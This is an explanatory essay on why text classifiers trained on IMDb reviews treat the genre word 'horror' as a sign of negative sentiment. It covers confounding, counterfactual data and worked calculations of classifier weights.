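# Predictive words and genuine evidence in text classifiers: "horror" in IMDb reviews

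## How can a word predict a label without being evidence for it?

A sentiment classifier is a program that sorts texts by the opinion their writers express. It learns from reviews already labeled "positive" or "negative", picking up whatever wording tends to go with each label. Many of the words it picks up, such as "excellent" and "dull", express an opinion. But classifiers trained on reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a website where the public rates films, also tend to treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review, although the word only names a kind of film.

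Take a short invented review:

> An excellent horror film. The cast is superb, and I watched it again the next night.

A word predicts a label if it appears more often under that label than under the other, but it is evidence for the label only if the reviewer uses it to say something for or against the film. "Excellent" and "superb" meet both conditions here. "Horror" leans negative on IMDb, but this reviewer uses it only to name the genre of a film they loved. A review can also express an opinion through words that don't express it individually. Watching a film again the next night, as described at the end of this review, is a strong recommendation, although "watched", "again" and "night" praise nothing by themselves. *Thumbs up?*, a 2002 paper on film reviews by Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, gives "How could anyone sit through this movie?" as a negative example in which no single word is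 obviously negative.

A predictive feature is a property of the text that is statistically associated with the label in a given dataset. Genuine evidence is a part of the text that a competent reader would cite as a reason for the label. "Excellent" is both, but "horror" is only a predictive feature.

### A classifier that adds up words

The plainest text classifier is logistic regression on a bag of words. The bag is a list of counts, one for each word in the vocabulary, and it ignores word order, so "not good, just long" and "good, not just long" produce the same bag. (Strictly, the unit is the token, which may be a word or a piece of a word.) During training the classifier acquires a weight for every word. To classify a review it multiplies each count $x_i$ by the word's weight $w_i$, adds up the products, and adds a constant $b$, the bias:

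$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

The sum $z$ can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts it into a probability between 0 and 1 that the review is positive. The classifier outputs "positive" if this probability is above 0.5, which happens exactly when $z$ is above zero.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a review contains "excellent" (weight 1.1), "superb" (0.9) and "horror" (−0.6), and that everything else contributes nothing. Then $z$ is 1.4 and the probability is 0.80. Replacing "horror" with a word of weight zero raises $z$ to 2.0 and the probability to 0.88. The classifier gets the review right either way, but "horror" lowers the probability by eight percentage points even though it only names the film's genre.

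When a review contains little praise, the weight on a word that isn't evidence can decide the label. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) reports a classifier that labelled the sentence "Really good movie" negative. In its data, "film" was associated with high ratings and "movie" with low ones, although the two words mean the same thing. The classifier gave "good" a weight of 0.231 and "movie" a weight of −0.236, so "movie" outweighed the only clear praise in the sentence.

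Some of the confusion here comes from the word "evidence". Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe $z$ as the weighted sum of "the evidence for the class". In that usage, anything that changes the sum is evidence, including "horror" at −0.6. Someone who asks for evidence that a reviewer disliked a film is using the word more narrowly.

A neural classifier stacks many of these units in layers, with each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as inputs, and it learns its own features from the text. A word has no single weight in such a classifier, because its effect depends on the words around it.

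### What an IMDb label records

Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) released the dataset used in the "horror" example with *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*. They collected 50,000 IMDb reviews and split them evenly into training and test sets. On IMDb's ten-star scale, they labeled reviews with four stars or fewer negative and those with seven or more positive, and left out the rest. Half of the reviews are positive and half negative, so random guessing scores 50%.

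Each review's label comes from its writer's star rating, so nobody had to read the review to label it. *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, the dataset's documentation, gives the sample file name "200_8.txt" for review number 200, which is labeled positive only because its writer gave eight stars. The label doesn't show which words in the review, if any, express the opinion behind the rating.

Maas and colleagues worried about classifiers learning the wrong words. In an older collection of 2,000 film reviews, they found that 1,299 shared a film with at least one other review. Of the 406 films with several reviews, 249 had the same label on all of them. When that collection was split in the usual way, about half of the test reviews had a training review of the same film with the same label. A classifier could do well by memorising that a character's name goes with "positive". So in the new dataset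 they allowed at most 30 reviews per film and used different films for training and testing, with the aim of "focusing attention on genuine sentiment features".

The precaution works against character names but does little about genre, since horror films can appear on both sides of the split. If "horror" leans negative in the training reviews, it will probably lean negative in the test reviews too, and a classifier that uses it will score higher. The even balance of labels doesn't help either, because it holds for the collection as a whole and isn't enforced within each genre. A simple bag-of-words classifier in the original paper got 87.8% of the test reviews right, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from opinion words and how much from words like "horror".

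### Genre as a confounder

The usual way to think about such a word is with a diagram of three nodes: the film's genre, the word "horror" in the review, and the star rating. One arrow runs from genre to the word, because people who review horror films tend to mention the genre. Another runs from genre to the rating, because some genres get lower ratings than others. No arrow joins the word and the rating, but they are still correlated in the data because the word indicates the genre, and the genre helps predict the rating.

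A confounder is a factor that influences both a text's words and its label, as genre does here. "Horror" is a confounded word because it is associated with the label only through genre. The causal diagram for "excellent" would be different, with an arrow directly from the reviewer's verdict to the word. Jurafsky and Martin put genre first among the confounders that a researcher should control for when studying what is associated with negative film reviews.

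Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, draw the link between genre and rating more cautiously, as a dashed line, because genre need not cause low ratings. People who like romantic comedies may give higher ratings to all films than people who like horror do. The link may also come from how the data was collected. If a dataset included only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies got that many but only excellent horror films did, "horror" would predict high ratings instead of low ones, even though reviewers meant the same thing by the word.

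Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, turn the same idea into a test. They call an association spurious if it comes from confounding rather than a causal path. The test is roughly to change a feature and check whether the label still applies. Changing "horror" to "western" in the invented review leaves it positive, but changing "excellent" to "dreadful" and "superb" to "wooden" makes it negative. The paper also traces the difficulty to the way machine learning poses its problem. "What conveys this document's sentiment?" is hard to answer, so researchers substitute "which documents are likely to carry the label 'positive'?", which they can answer by fitting a model to data. Confounded words help answer this second question because they predict the label.

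### Association, weight and reason

So three properties of a word need separate names, and people often infer one from another.

A word's association with a label is a property of the dataset, and one can measure it by counting. The IMDb dataset includes a file that lists an expected rating for every word in its vocabulary. A word's weight is a property of a trained model. It usually follows association to some degree, but two classifiers trained on the same reviews can give the same word different weights, and the weight also depends on which other words carry the same information. Whether a word is a reason for the label depends on how the reviewer uses it in a particular text, so one has to read the text to find out.

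| Property of the word | Where it belongs | How one finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Association with the label | The dataset | Count the labels of the reviews that contain the word |
| Weight | The trained model | Inspect the model |
| Being a reason | The text and its reader | Read the review, or ask people who have |

*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) shows that a classifier's weights reveal little about why a word predicts a label. Its motivating example is a bag-of-words logistic regression fitted to film reviews. Among the words with large positive weights were "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", which praise a film, and "animated" and "spielberg", which describe one. The weights don't record this difference. The paper counts an association as genuine if, all else being equal, "one would expect" the word to be a determining factor in the label. This leaves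 the decision to a human reader, which seems right, but it makes the criterion only as firm as readers' agreement. Saliency explanations score each token for its influence on one prediction, so they describe the model's behavior rather than whether a word is genuine evidence.

### Early attempts to find the reasons

The problem is about as old as the field. Turney's *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002) classified reviews without labelled training data. The method extracted two-word phrases containing an adjective or adverb, then used a search engine to estimate whether each phrase appeared more often near "excellent" or near "poor" on the web. It classified a review as a recommendation if its phrases leaned towards "excellent" on average. It correctly classified 84% of car reviews and 80% of bank reviews, but only 66% of film reviews.

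Among the errors Turney examined was a five-star review of *The Matrix* that had been classified as negative. It contained the phrase "more evil", which scored −4.384, although the reviewer was admiring the way a character spoke. "An evil character does not make a bad movie", Turney wrote. He distinguished a film's elements, such as its events and characters, from the style and quality of the film as a whole. A car with good parts is usually a good car, but a film with pleasant events is not necessarily a good film. The phrase "blue skies", for example, raised the score of an unfavourable review of *Pearl Harbor*. Adding a constant to every film's score to compensate for the violence and death in good films did not improve accuracy.

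Turney's phrase "more evil" got its score from the web at large, and the score was misleading for films, so it showed up as an error. "Horror" gets its weight from film reviews and helps to predict their labels, so there is no drop in test accuracy to reveal that the word isn't evidence for them.

In the same year, Pang and colleagues found that word lists chosen by people classified reviews less accurately than classifiers that learned from the data. They asked two graduate students to list good indicators of positive and negative sentiment, and counting the listed words classified 58% and 64% of reviews correctly. A third list of similar length, made after looking at word counts in the data, reached 69%. It included "still", "?" and "!". Few people would think of a question mark as a sign of dislike until they remember sentences like "What was the director thinking?" Classifiers that learned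 from all the common words did better again, with the best at 82.9%. These results are a fair argument for selecting words from the data, but that method will select "spielberg" as readily as "?".

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) address the "credit assignment" problem that a learning algorithm faces when any of hundreds of words might be responsible for a label. They asked annotators to highlight "rationales", the words and phrases that indicate that someone should or should not see the film. The guidelines allowed annotators to skim plot summaries and did not require them to mark every rationale. One of the three authors annotated 1,800 reviews, with between eight and nine rationales per review.

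To use the rationales, they made copies of each training review, each with one rationale deleted, and trained the classifier to be less sure of the label on the copy than on the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. They also trained ordinary classifiers on reviews with text removed. Deleting all the rationales hurt accuracy badly, but keeping only the rationales hurt it even more. Some of the useful material outside the rationales must have been opinion that the annotator hadn't marked, and some may well have been confounded words, but the experiment can't separate the two.

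In a smaller trial with four annotators, between 75% and 91% of each person's rationales overlapped with somebody else's, though even a single shared word counted as overlap. Occasionally two annotators marked the same passage in support of opposite labels, including one that began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

In *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022), 332 people labelled the same ten reviews from the IMDb dataset and marked the text that gave their reasons. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was close to 1 for the labels and around 0.3 for the reasons. Part of that gap arose because people marked different amounts of text for the same reason. Those who could drag the cursor across the text tended to mark whole phrases such as "worst movie I have seen", while those who had to click on single words, and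 whose instructions mentioned only words, tended to mark "worst". Whatever their instructions, nearly everyone chose the same few words in each review, but they disagreed about negation, complicated sentences and passages that only hinted at an opinion.

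## Why does "horror" go with negative reviews on IMDb?

The evidence that it does comes mainly from Kaushik and colleagues, who trained classifiers on a small sample of the IMDb dataset and looked at which words got the largest weights. They left out the longest fifth of the reviews, drew 2,500 of the rest with equal numbers of each label, and used 1,707 of these for training. One of their classifiers was a support vector machine, which gives each word a single weight, as logistic regression does. (The researchers first scaled down the counts of words that turn up in many reviews.)

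"Horror" was among the strongest negative words and "romantic" among the strongest positive ones. They had odd company:

| Direction | High-weight words that Kaushik and colleagues call "seemingly irrelevant" |
|---|---|
| Positive | romantic, will, my, has, especially, life, works, both, it, its, lives, gives |
| Negative | horror, own, jesus, cannot, even, instead, minutes, your, effort, script, seems, something |

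The label "irrelevant" fits some of these words better than others. "Cannot" and "instead" come naturally in a complaint, and so does "minutes", since people seldom count the minutes of a film they are enjoying. "Jesus" is harder to explain, and its pattern may be due to chance. With 1,707 reviews and a vocabulary of many thousands of words, some words will appear more often in one class of review by luck.

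The full dataset comes with a file of expected ratings for words, in which chance can produce extreme values. Northeastern University's *DS2000 (Spring 2019, NCH) :: Lecture 7b* (2019), a set of lecture notes for a programming course, prints some of these values, which range from −4.5 to 4.5. The values for "terrible" (−2.18), "boring" (−1.79) and "great" (1.09) fit the words' meanings. But "doorknobs" and "rectangle" have −4.5, while "linoleum" and "stuttgart" have 4.5, presumably because each occurs in only a few reviews. Chance can't explain the values of very common words, though. "Movie" has −0.25 and "film" has 0.15, so the difference that led a classifier to label "Really good movie" negative exists in this dataset too.

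The same file has a value for "horror", but the lecture notes don't include it. Nobody seems to have published a count of the positive and negative reviews that contain the word, although anyone with the dataset could make one in a few lines of code. The published evidence that "horror" goes with negative reviews is therefore the word's weight in trained models.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues returned to the pair in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), this time giving the positive word as "romance", and wrote that both words communicate genre, not sentiment. The genre explanation assumes that reviews of horror films tend to use the word "horror", which hardly needs an argument, and that horror films get worse reviews than other films, which needs data.

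### Do horror films get lower ratings?

Probably, but the published figures disagree about how much lower.

In *Discovering Latent Patterns from the Analysis of User-Curated Movie Lists*, Greene and Cunningham (2013) collected 249,261 titles from IMDb, including television programmes, and compared each genre's average rating with the number of user lists its titles appeared on. Genres that appeared on more lists generally had higher ratings. Horror was a clear outlier, with an average rating considerably lower than its number of lists would predict. On inspection, they attributed this largely to low-rated B-movies. They plotted the averages but did not give the figures.

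*Once Upon a Time in Hollywood*, an undated web article about film genres, gives average ratings for the ten most common genres on IMDb. Documentaries had the highest average, at 7.2, followed by drama at 6.3 and romance at 6.1, while horror had the lowest, at 4.8. A film with several genres counted towards each of them. The article doesn't give the number of films it averaged, so the figures are best taken as rough.

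Bahraminasr and Vafaei-Sadr (2020) gathered 79,793 titles for *IMDb data from Two Generations, from 1979 to 2019*, and their results differ most from the other sources. They found that average ratings hardly vary by genre, ranging from 5.77 to 5.96, with science fiction, westerns and musicals lowest. They kept only titles with more than 100 votes, which would remove many obscure films and perhaps the worst low-budget horror. This probably doesn't explain the whole discrepancy, because a spread of 0.2 is hard to reconcile with a documentary average of 7.2. Two of the three sources suggest that horror is rated unusually low, and none puts it near the top.

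There may be a surplus of bad horror films because they can still be profitable. According to Stat Significant's *Why Do People Like Horror Films?*, an essay in a newsletter about film statistics, horror films have much smaller budgets than average and a loyal audience that turns up regardless of quality. Even those with low user ratings tend to earn good returns. A mediocre drama will probably lose money, so fewer producers have a reason to make one. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues also mention a link between genre and production quality as the sort of background relationship that may not hold in other data.

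The essay also cites a 2022 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans in which horror was the most divisive genre by a wide margin. Divisiveness explains low ratings less well than it seems to, because a genre that people either love or hate gets many ten-star ratings as well as many one-star ratings. Its average falls only if more raters hate it than love it, and people who hate horror can avoid watching it.

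All these figures describe films, whereas the dataset's labels describe reviews. IMDb users can rate a film without reviewing it, and Bahraminasr and Vafaei-Sadr suggest that writing a review is less impulsive than rating. The dataset also limits the number of reviews per film and excludes reviews with middling ratings. The average of 4.8 for horror films therefore doesn't determine what share of their reviews are labeled negative.

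One could measure that share directly. Nyberg (2018), in *Classifying movie genres by analyzing text reviews*, took 7,000 training reviews from the same dataset, half of them positive, followed each review's link to the film's IMDb page, and recorded the genres listed there. Counting the positive and negative labels for each genre would have taken little more work, but Nyberg wanted to predict genre from the text and did not use the labels.

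The prediction bears on the other half of the explanation, that a review's wording reveals the film's genre. Nyberg's best method predicted a film's genres from those of the three most similar reviews. It got the complete set of genres right for 55.4% of test reviews, a demanding standard when most films have three. However, Nyberg let reviews of the same film appear in both the training and test sets, so some of the success may come from finding another review of the same film through a title or a character's name.

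### A worked example with 10,000 reviews

Genre alone can produce the association. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 10,000 reviews are negative. If 1,000 of the reviews are of horror films and 650 of those (65%) are negative, then 4,350 of the other 9,000 (48%) are negative.

Now suppose that "horror" occurs in 60% of the reviews of horror films and in 2% of the others, and that the reviewer's opinion makes no difference to this. Someone who loved a horror film is exactly as likely to use the word as someone who hated it. The counts come out as follows:

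| Reviews | Negative | Positive | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror films, with the word "horror" | 390 | 210 | 65% |
| Horror films, without it | 260 | 140 | 65% |
| Other films, with the word "horror" | 87 | 93 | 48% |
| Other films, without it | 4,263 | 4,557 | 48% |
| All reviews with the word "horror" | 477 | 303 | 61% |

Among all the reviews that contain "horror", 61% are negative, against 50% in the collection as a whole. A common way to express such a lean is the log likelihood ratio, which compares how often the word occurs under each label:

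$$\ln\frac{P(\text{horror}\mid\text{negative})}{P(\text{horror}\mid\text{positive})}=\ln\frac{477/5000}{303/5000}\approx 0.45$$

A word equally common under both labels scores zero, and one twice as common in negative reviews scores 0.69. A score of 0.45 is therefore fairly large for a word that, by construction, no reviewer chose because of their opinion.

The table also shows that "horror" helps a reader or classifier predict the verdict only when the genre is unknown. Reviews of horror films are negative 65% of the time whether or not they contain the word, and reviews of other films are negative 48% of the time either way.

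The 61% is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by how many of the reviews containing "horror" come from each. Horror films supply 600 of the 780, or 77%:

$$0.77 \times 65\% + 0.23 \times 48\% \approx 61\%$$

The lean toward negative reviews therefore depends on how badly horror films do. If only 55% of their reviews were negative, with everything else unchanged, "horror" would occur in 419 negative and 361 positive reviews. The negative share would drop to 54% and the log likelihood ratio to 0.15. The disagreement over genre ratings affects how strong a lean to expect from genre. The figures in *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood* make a strong lean easy to believe, but given those of Bahraminasr and Vafaei-Sadr, it would be surprising if genre produced much of one.

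If the same proportions held among the 1,707 reviews that Kaushik and colleagues used for training, about 133 would contain "horror", and about 81 of those would be negative. A neutral word that occurred in 133 reviews would lean at least that far in either direction about once in a hundred times. That would be fairly convincing for a single word chosen in advance, but it is less so for a word picked from the top of a list of thousands. The case for "horror" is stronger than the case for "jesus" mostly because the genre data give an independent reason to expect "horror" to appear more often in negative reviews.

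### When "horror" is a verdict

Another possible explanation is that reviewers use "horror" in its everyday, unpleasant sense to condemn a film, as in "the acting was a horror". If enough reviewers did so, the word would go with negative reviews because it expressed criticism, and a classifier that counted it against a film would be partly right.

This differs from a problem with sentiment dictionaries, which give each word a fixed score for how pleasant or unpleasant it is. A program can rate a text by averaging the scores of its words, but those scores don't change when a word means something different in a film review. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* gives the example of "joke", which is positive in a sentence about somebody who tells funny jokes and negative in "This movie is a joke". Turney's "more evil" is a similar case.

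In *Towards a Science of Human Stories*, Reagan (2017) tested six dictionary methods on four collections of text and found them unsuitable for single sentences but generally robust on longer texts. Stray misreadings should cancel out over a long text, but misreadings of genre words may not, because a long review of a horror film is likely to contain many words such as "blood", "screaming" and "death", which these methods would all misread as negative.

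Sentiment dictionaries can even create the associations they are used to find. Stat Significant's *What Makes a Movie Hateable?* ran 20,000 online reviews through a sentiment algorithm, then looked for words that were unusually common in the negative ones, which included "gore" and "suicide". People may dislike films with gore and suicide in them. But if the algorithm scores "suicide" as an unpleasant word, it will tend to rate reviews that mention suicide as negative, so the finding will partly repeat the algorithm's own word scores.

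The IMDb result doesn't have this flaw, because its labels come from star ratings. A bag-of-words classifier also starts training with no information about what "horror" means, so the word's unpleasant associations can affect its weight only through how reviewers use it. (A neural model already trained on other text might have learned those associations there.) For the bag-of-words classifier, their effect depends on how often reviewers use "horror" as a verdict on a film.

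The obvious way to find out is to read the reviews. One of the dataset's one-star reviews, printed in full in the Northeastern University notes, opens with "I've always loved horror flicks". The writer mentions *The Exorcist* and *Black Christmas* approvingly, then calls the film under review "trash" and its acting the worst ever. A count by label would include this among the negative reviews containing "horror", even though the reviewer uses the word for a genre they love. Another review might use it to describe a film's subject, as in "the horror of the trenches", rather than to name a genre or make a complaint. Someone could sort a few hundred occurrences into these uses in an afternoon.

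A second way is to count within genres, which requires no judgement about meaning. In the worked example, "horror" made no difference among reviews of films that weren't horror films. Suppose that 60 more negative reviews in that group, which didn't contain the word before, now use it to condemn the film. The word then occurs in 147 negative and 93 positive reviews in the group, so 61% of the reviews with it are negative, compared with 48% of those without it. In the whole collection, the negative share of reviews with "horror" rises only from 61% to 64%. A negative lean within the non-horror group therefore suggests that reviewers use the word as a verdict, while the lack of one points to genre. IMDb's genres are broad, however, so a little of the genre effect will remain if thrillers with elements of horror get both more mentions of the word and worse reviews than other thrillers.

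The pairing of "horror" with "romantic" can't settle whether genre is the reason, because horror is unpleasant and romance is pleasant, so both explanations predict the same signs. A genre with a gloomy name but high ratings would be a better test. Greene and Cunningham found that film noir, a small genre of mostly crime and drama films from the 1930s to the 1950s, had the highest average ratings of any genre. "Noir" is French for "black". If the word leans positive in the IMDb reviews, genre is the more likely explanation.

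Reviews of other things, such as restaurants, offer a further check. The genre explanation predicts that "horror" won't go with negative restaurant reviews, because restaurants don't have film genres. But a diner who writes that the service was a horror still means it as a complaint.

The best evidence so far comes from people whom Kaushik and colleagues hired to rewrite the reviews, reversing the verdict without unnecessary changes. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues report that every review containing "horror" kept the word. An editor turning "the acting was a horror" into praise would almost certainly have had to change the word, which suggests that the verdict sense was rare in the sample. But the researchers' account of the edits is inexact, which weakens this evidence. They write that the editors never changed any of the high-weight words listed above, yet their appendix lists "even" among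 the words editors most often removed when making a negative review positive. "Horror" isn't among the ten most frequent removals, but editors may still have removed it a few times. Genre looks like the main reason "horror" goes with negative reviews, with a small contribution from the verdict sense that nobody has measured.

### Spielberg, Seagal and free books

The same pattern occurs with names. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* used a different collection, of 10,662 single sentences from film reviews. It reports a large negative weight for "seagal" as well as the positive weight for "spielberg". Many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews. Steven Seagal is an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, and his name had a weight further from zero than the word "failure". Here the confounder is who made the film or appeared in it. The association may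 not hold for later films. If Spielberg made a bad film, his name would still push its reviews towards "positive".

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* reports a similar case in Kindle book reviews, where a classifier trained on 10,000 sentences, half of them positive, gave "free" a weight of −1.41. A typical sentence was "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", where "boring" expresses the criticism. People generally like free things, so an unpleasant connotation can't explain the negative weight. One possible reason is that free books reach readers who wouldn't have paid for them and are less likely to enjoy them. But "free" can also be part of the criticism, as in "at least it was free".

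## Why does a trained classifier give the word weight?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to predict the labels as well as possible, and "horror" helps predict them. In the worked example, 61% of the reviews that contain the word are negative, so "negative" is the better guess for such a review when there is no other information about its verdict.

### The best prediction uses the genre

Most reviews offer other clues, but "horror" still changes the best estimate, even next to fairly strong praise. Suppose a review with "horror" also contains a word of praise that is six times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. Of the 780 reviews that contain "horror", 477 are negative and 303 are positive, so the odds of a negative verdict are 1.57 to 1. The word of praise divides those odds by six, which leaves 0.26 to 1, or a probability of about 21%. On the word of praise alone,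 the probability would be 14%.

This calculation assumes that the two words are independent given the label. That is, among negative reviews, those with "horror" are as likely as the rest to contain the word of praise, and the same is true among positive reviews. This assumption often fails. "Horror", "gore" and "slasher" tend to appear in the same reviews, so multiplying their odds together would count the genre three times. Logistic regression fits all its weights jointly, so it can divide the genre's influence among such words.

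Taking logarithms turns the same calculation into the weighted sum of a bag-of-words classifier. The word of praise contributes ln 6, or 1.79, and "horror" contributes −0.45, which is the log likelihood ratio from the worked example with its sign reversed because the classifier scores positivity. The total is 1.34, which the sigmoid function converts into a 79% probability that the review is positive. The ideal weight for "horror" in this example is therefore −0.45, not zero.

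Logistic regression arrives at such a weight by comparing its predictions with the labels. If $p$ is the predicted probability that a review is positive, and $y$ is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, training settles on a weight for word $i$ when

$$\sum_{\text{reviews}} x_i\,(p-y)=0$$

After training, the classifier's predictions have to be right on average for the reviews that contain a given word. Of the reviews with "horror", 39% are positive. Suppose the classifier starts with only opinion words, and its predictions average 80% for positive reviews and 20% for negative ones. Its predictions for the reviews with "horror" then average 43%, which is too high, so training pushes the weight of "horror" below zero. If the opinion words had made every verdict certain, the average would have been 39% from the start, and the weight would have stayed at zero. "Horror" gets its weight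 because genre predicts the verdict and the opinion words leave some doubt about it.

Using "horror" improves accuracy only slightly. A classifier that labeled every review with "horror" negative and every other review positive would get 51.7% of the 10,000 reviews right, barely better than guessing. In a classifier that also uses other words, "horror" changes the label only when those words nearly balance. It outweighs a single word of praise if that word is less than 1.57 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

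Giving the word weight improves prediction, however small the gain, so ordinary training keeps that weight. In their survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) observe that when the goal is accurate prediction, any statistical correlation is admissible, whatever its cause. This holds as long as the test data resemble the training data.

### Opinion and genre in a linear model

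The 2020 paper by Kaushik and colleagues reduces the problem to four variables, so that one can calculate the weights exactly. A hidden common cause $z$ (not the classifier's weighted sum) influences two features of a review, the language of opinion ($x_1$) and the language of genre ($x_2$). Only $x_1$ influences the label $y$, which is a number here, like a star rating. The paper leaves $z$ abstract, but for films it could be something like the budget, which affects both a film's quality and its genre.

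Each variable is a multiple of its cause plus some random variation of its own, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution:

$$x_1=bz+u_1,\qquad x_2=cz+u_2,\qquad y=ax_1+u_y$$

Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, then finds the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ that make the average of $(y-\beta_1x_1-\beta_2x_2)^2$ as small as possible. The weight on genre comes out as

$$\beta_2=\frac{\text{Var}(x_1)\,\text{Cov}(x_2,y)-\text{Cov}(x_1,x_2)\,\text{Cov}(x_1,y)}{\text{Var}(x_1)\,\text{Var}(x_2)-\text{Cov}(x_1,x_2)^2}$$

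Here Var is the variance, which measures how spread out a quantity is, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The formula for $\beta_1$ is the same with $x_1$ and $x_2$ swapped.

Suppose $a$, $b$, $c$ and all the variances of the random parts are 1. Each feature then has a variance of 2. The covariance is 2 between $x_1$ and $y$, 1 between $x_2$ and $y$, and 1 between the two features. The numerator of the genre weight is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2, so that weight is zero, and the opinion weight is 1. Genre is correlated with the label, but the opinion language accounts for all of that correlation.

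The result changes if the model gets only a blurred reading of the opinion. Suppose that what it receives is $x_1$ plus measurement noise of variance $s$. The variance of the first feature rises to 2 + $s$ while every covariance stays the same, and the weights become

$$\beta_1=\frac{3}{3+2s},\qquad \beta_2=\frac{s}{3+2s}$$

With $s$ = 1.5, the opinion weight falls to 0.5 and the genre weight rises to 0.25. Least squares puts less weight on the noisy opinion reading and uses genre to help estimate the true opinion. At $s$ = 3, the two weights are equal. As $s$ grows, the opinion weight approaches 0 and the genre weight approaches 0.5, the weight genre would have as the only feature.

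Giving weight to genre reduces the average squared error. With $s$ = 1.5, the error is 1.75 for the model with both features and 1.86 for the best model that uses opinion alone. In the general formula, the genre weight is proportional to $a \times b \times c \times s$, so it is zero if the noise is zero or any of the three links is missing.

Noise on the genre feature has the opposite effect. If $x_2$ also has noise of variance 1.5, its weight drops from 0.25 to 0.13 and the opinion weight rises slightly, to 0.53. Kaushik and colleagues then tested this idea on real reviews by replacing words at random.

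### When the opinion comes before the words

In the model so far, the text determines the label, as it does when an annotator reads a review and decides whether it is positive. Researchers call this the causal setting, because the classifier predicts an effect from its cause. In the anticausal setting, the reviewer's opinion influences the words, so the classifier has to infer the cause from its effect.

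The anticausal model has one more hidden variable, the film's genre. The common cause $z$ influences both the genre and the reviewer's opinion $y$. The opinion then produces the opinion language $x_1$, and the genre produces the genre language $x_2$. With every coefficient and variance at 1 again, the weights are

$$\beta_1=\frac{5}{8+3s},\qquad \beta_2=\frac{1+s}{8+3s}$$

This time genre has a positive weight even when $s$ is zero:

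| Noise $s$ on the opinion language | Causal: opinion weight | Causal: genre weight | Anticausal: opinion weight | Anticausal: genre weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Without limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |

A trained classifier gives "horror" weight because a reviewer's opinion influences the language of the review without fully determining it. Some people write coolly about films they loved, so even a perfect reading of the opinion language leaves doubt about the verdict, and genre reduces that doubt. The 10,000 reviews are also an anticausal example, meaning that the verdict influences the words. A positive verdict made the word of praise six times more likely but didn't guarantee it, and "horror" got a weight of −0.45 even though the classifier read every word correctly.

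*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) classifies tasks by whether the text or the label came first when the data were collected. It treats review sentiment as anticausal because the writer's sentiment leads to the review. Veitch and colleagues treat the star ratings of film reviews the same way.

Not every reviewer works in that order, though. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, distinguish people who rate first and then justify the rating from people who describe their experience, weigh the pros and cons, and then choose a rating. In a third process, someone else reads the review and infers the writer's rating.

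Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to distinguish the two kinds of reviewer using only their reviews. They scored the sentiment of every sentence, then counted a review as text-first if its star rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, and as sentiment-first if it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one. They used the second average because psychologists have found that people's quick judgements of an experience depend mostly on its peak and its end. By this test, 56% of 34,851 Yelp reviews, 54% of 2,582 Amazon reviews and 39% of 9,696 app reviews were text-first.

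I would not rely on these percentages, because the method puts every review into one of two groups, so a measure unrelated to how people write could also produce a fairly even split. Nobody asked the reviewers how they chose their ratings, and even someone who decides on the number of stars while writing has usually reacted to the film beforehand. The anticausal version therefore seems to describe the IMDb dataset better, since the label is the writer's own rating. The causal version suits data that other people have labeled, as in *Explaining Why*.

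The choice between the causal and anticausal versions affects how much weight a better classifier would give "horror". In the causal version, a classifier that identified opinions perfectly would give the word no weight, but in the anticausal version it would still give it some, unless the text made the reviewer's verdict certain.

### What counts as noise in a real review

Kaushik and colleagues concede that text isn't literally observed with random noise, but argue that a model trained on a limited number of examples learns imperfect features, which has a similar effect.

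A bag-of-words classifier measures a reviewer's opinion imperfectly. It counts "good" in "not good" and a sarcastic "masterpiece" as praise, and it doesn't recognize that watching a film again the next night is a recommendation. Rare words are a problem even when their meaning is plain, since a word of praise that occurs in three of 1,707 training reviews provides very little data for learning its weight, whereas "horror" is probably far more common. Genre makes up for part of the information about opinion that the classifier misses.

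Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative. Their model treats opinion and genre as two separate variables, which real reviews don't offer. It also predicts a number by least squares, whereas a sentiment classifier chooses between two labels. The analysis is therefore more credible about the direction of the effect than about its size.

Limited data can also lead a classifier to give genre weight, even when the features contain no noise. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights (regularization), which keeps a model from fitting accidents of the sample. Khani and Liang (2020) give a small example in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. A model has to output 2 for a single training case in which a core feature and a spurious feature both equal 1. A weight of 2 on the core feature alone fits the case, but the squared weights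 then sum to 4. A weight of 1 on each feature fits equally well, and the squared weights sum to only 2. A penalty on squared weights therefore favors splitting the weight between the two features, even though the spurious feature adds no information beyond the core feature.

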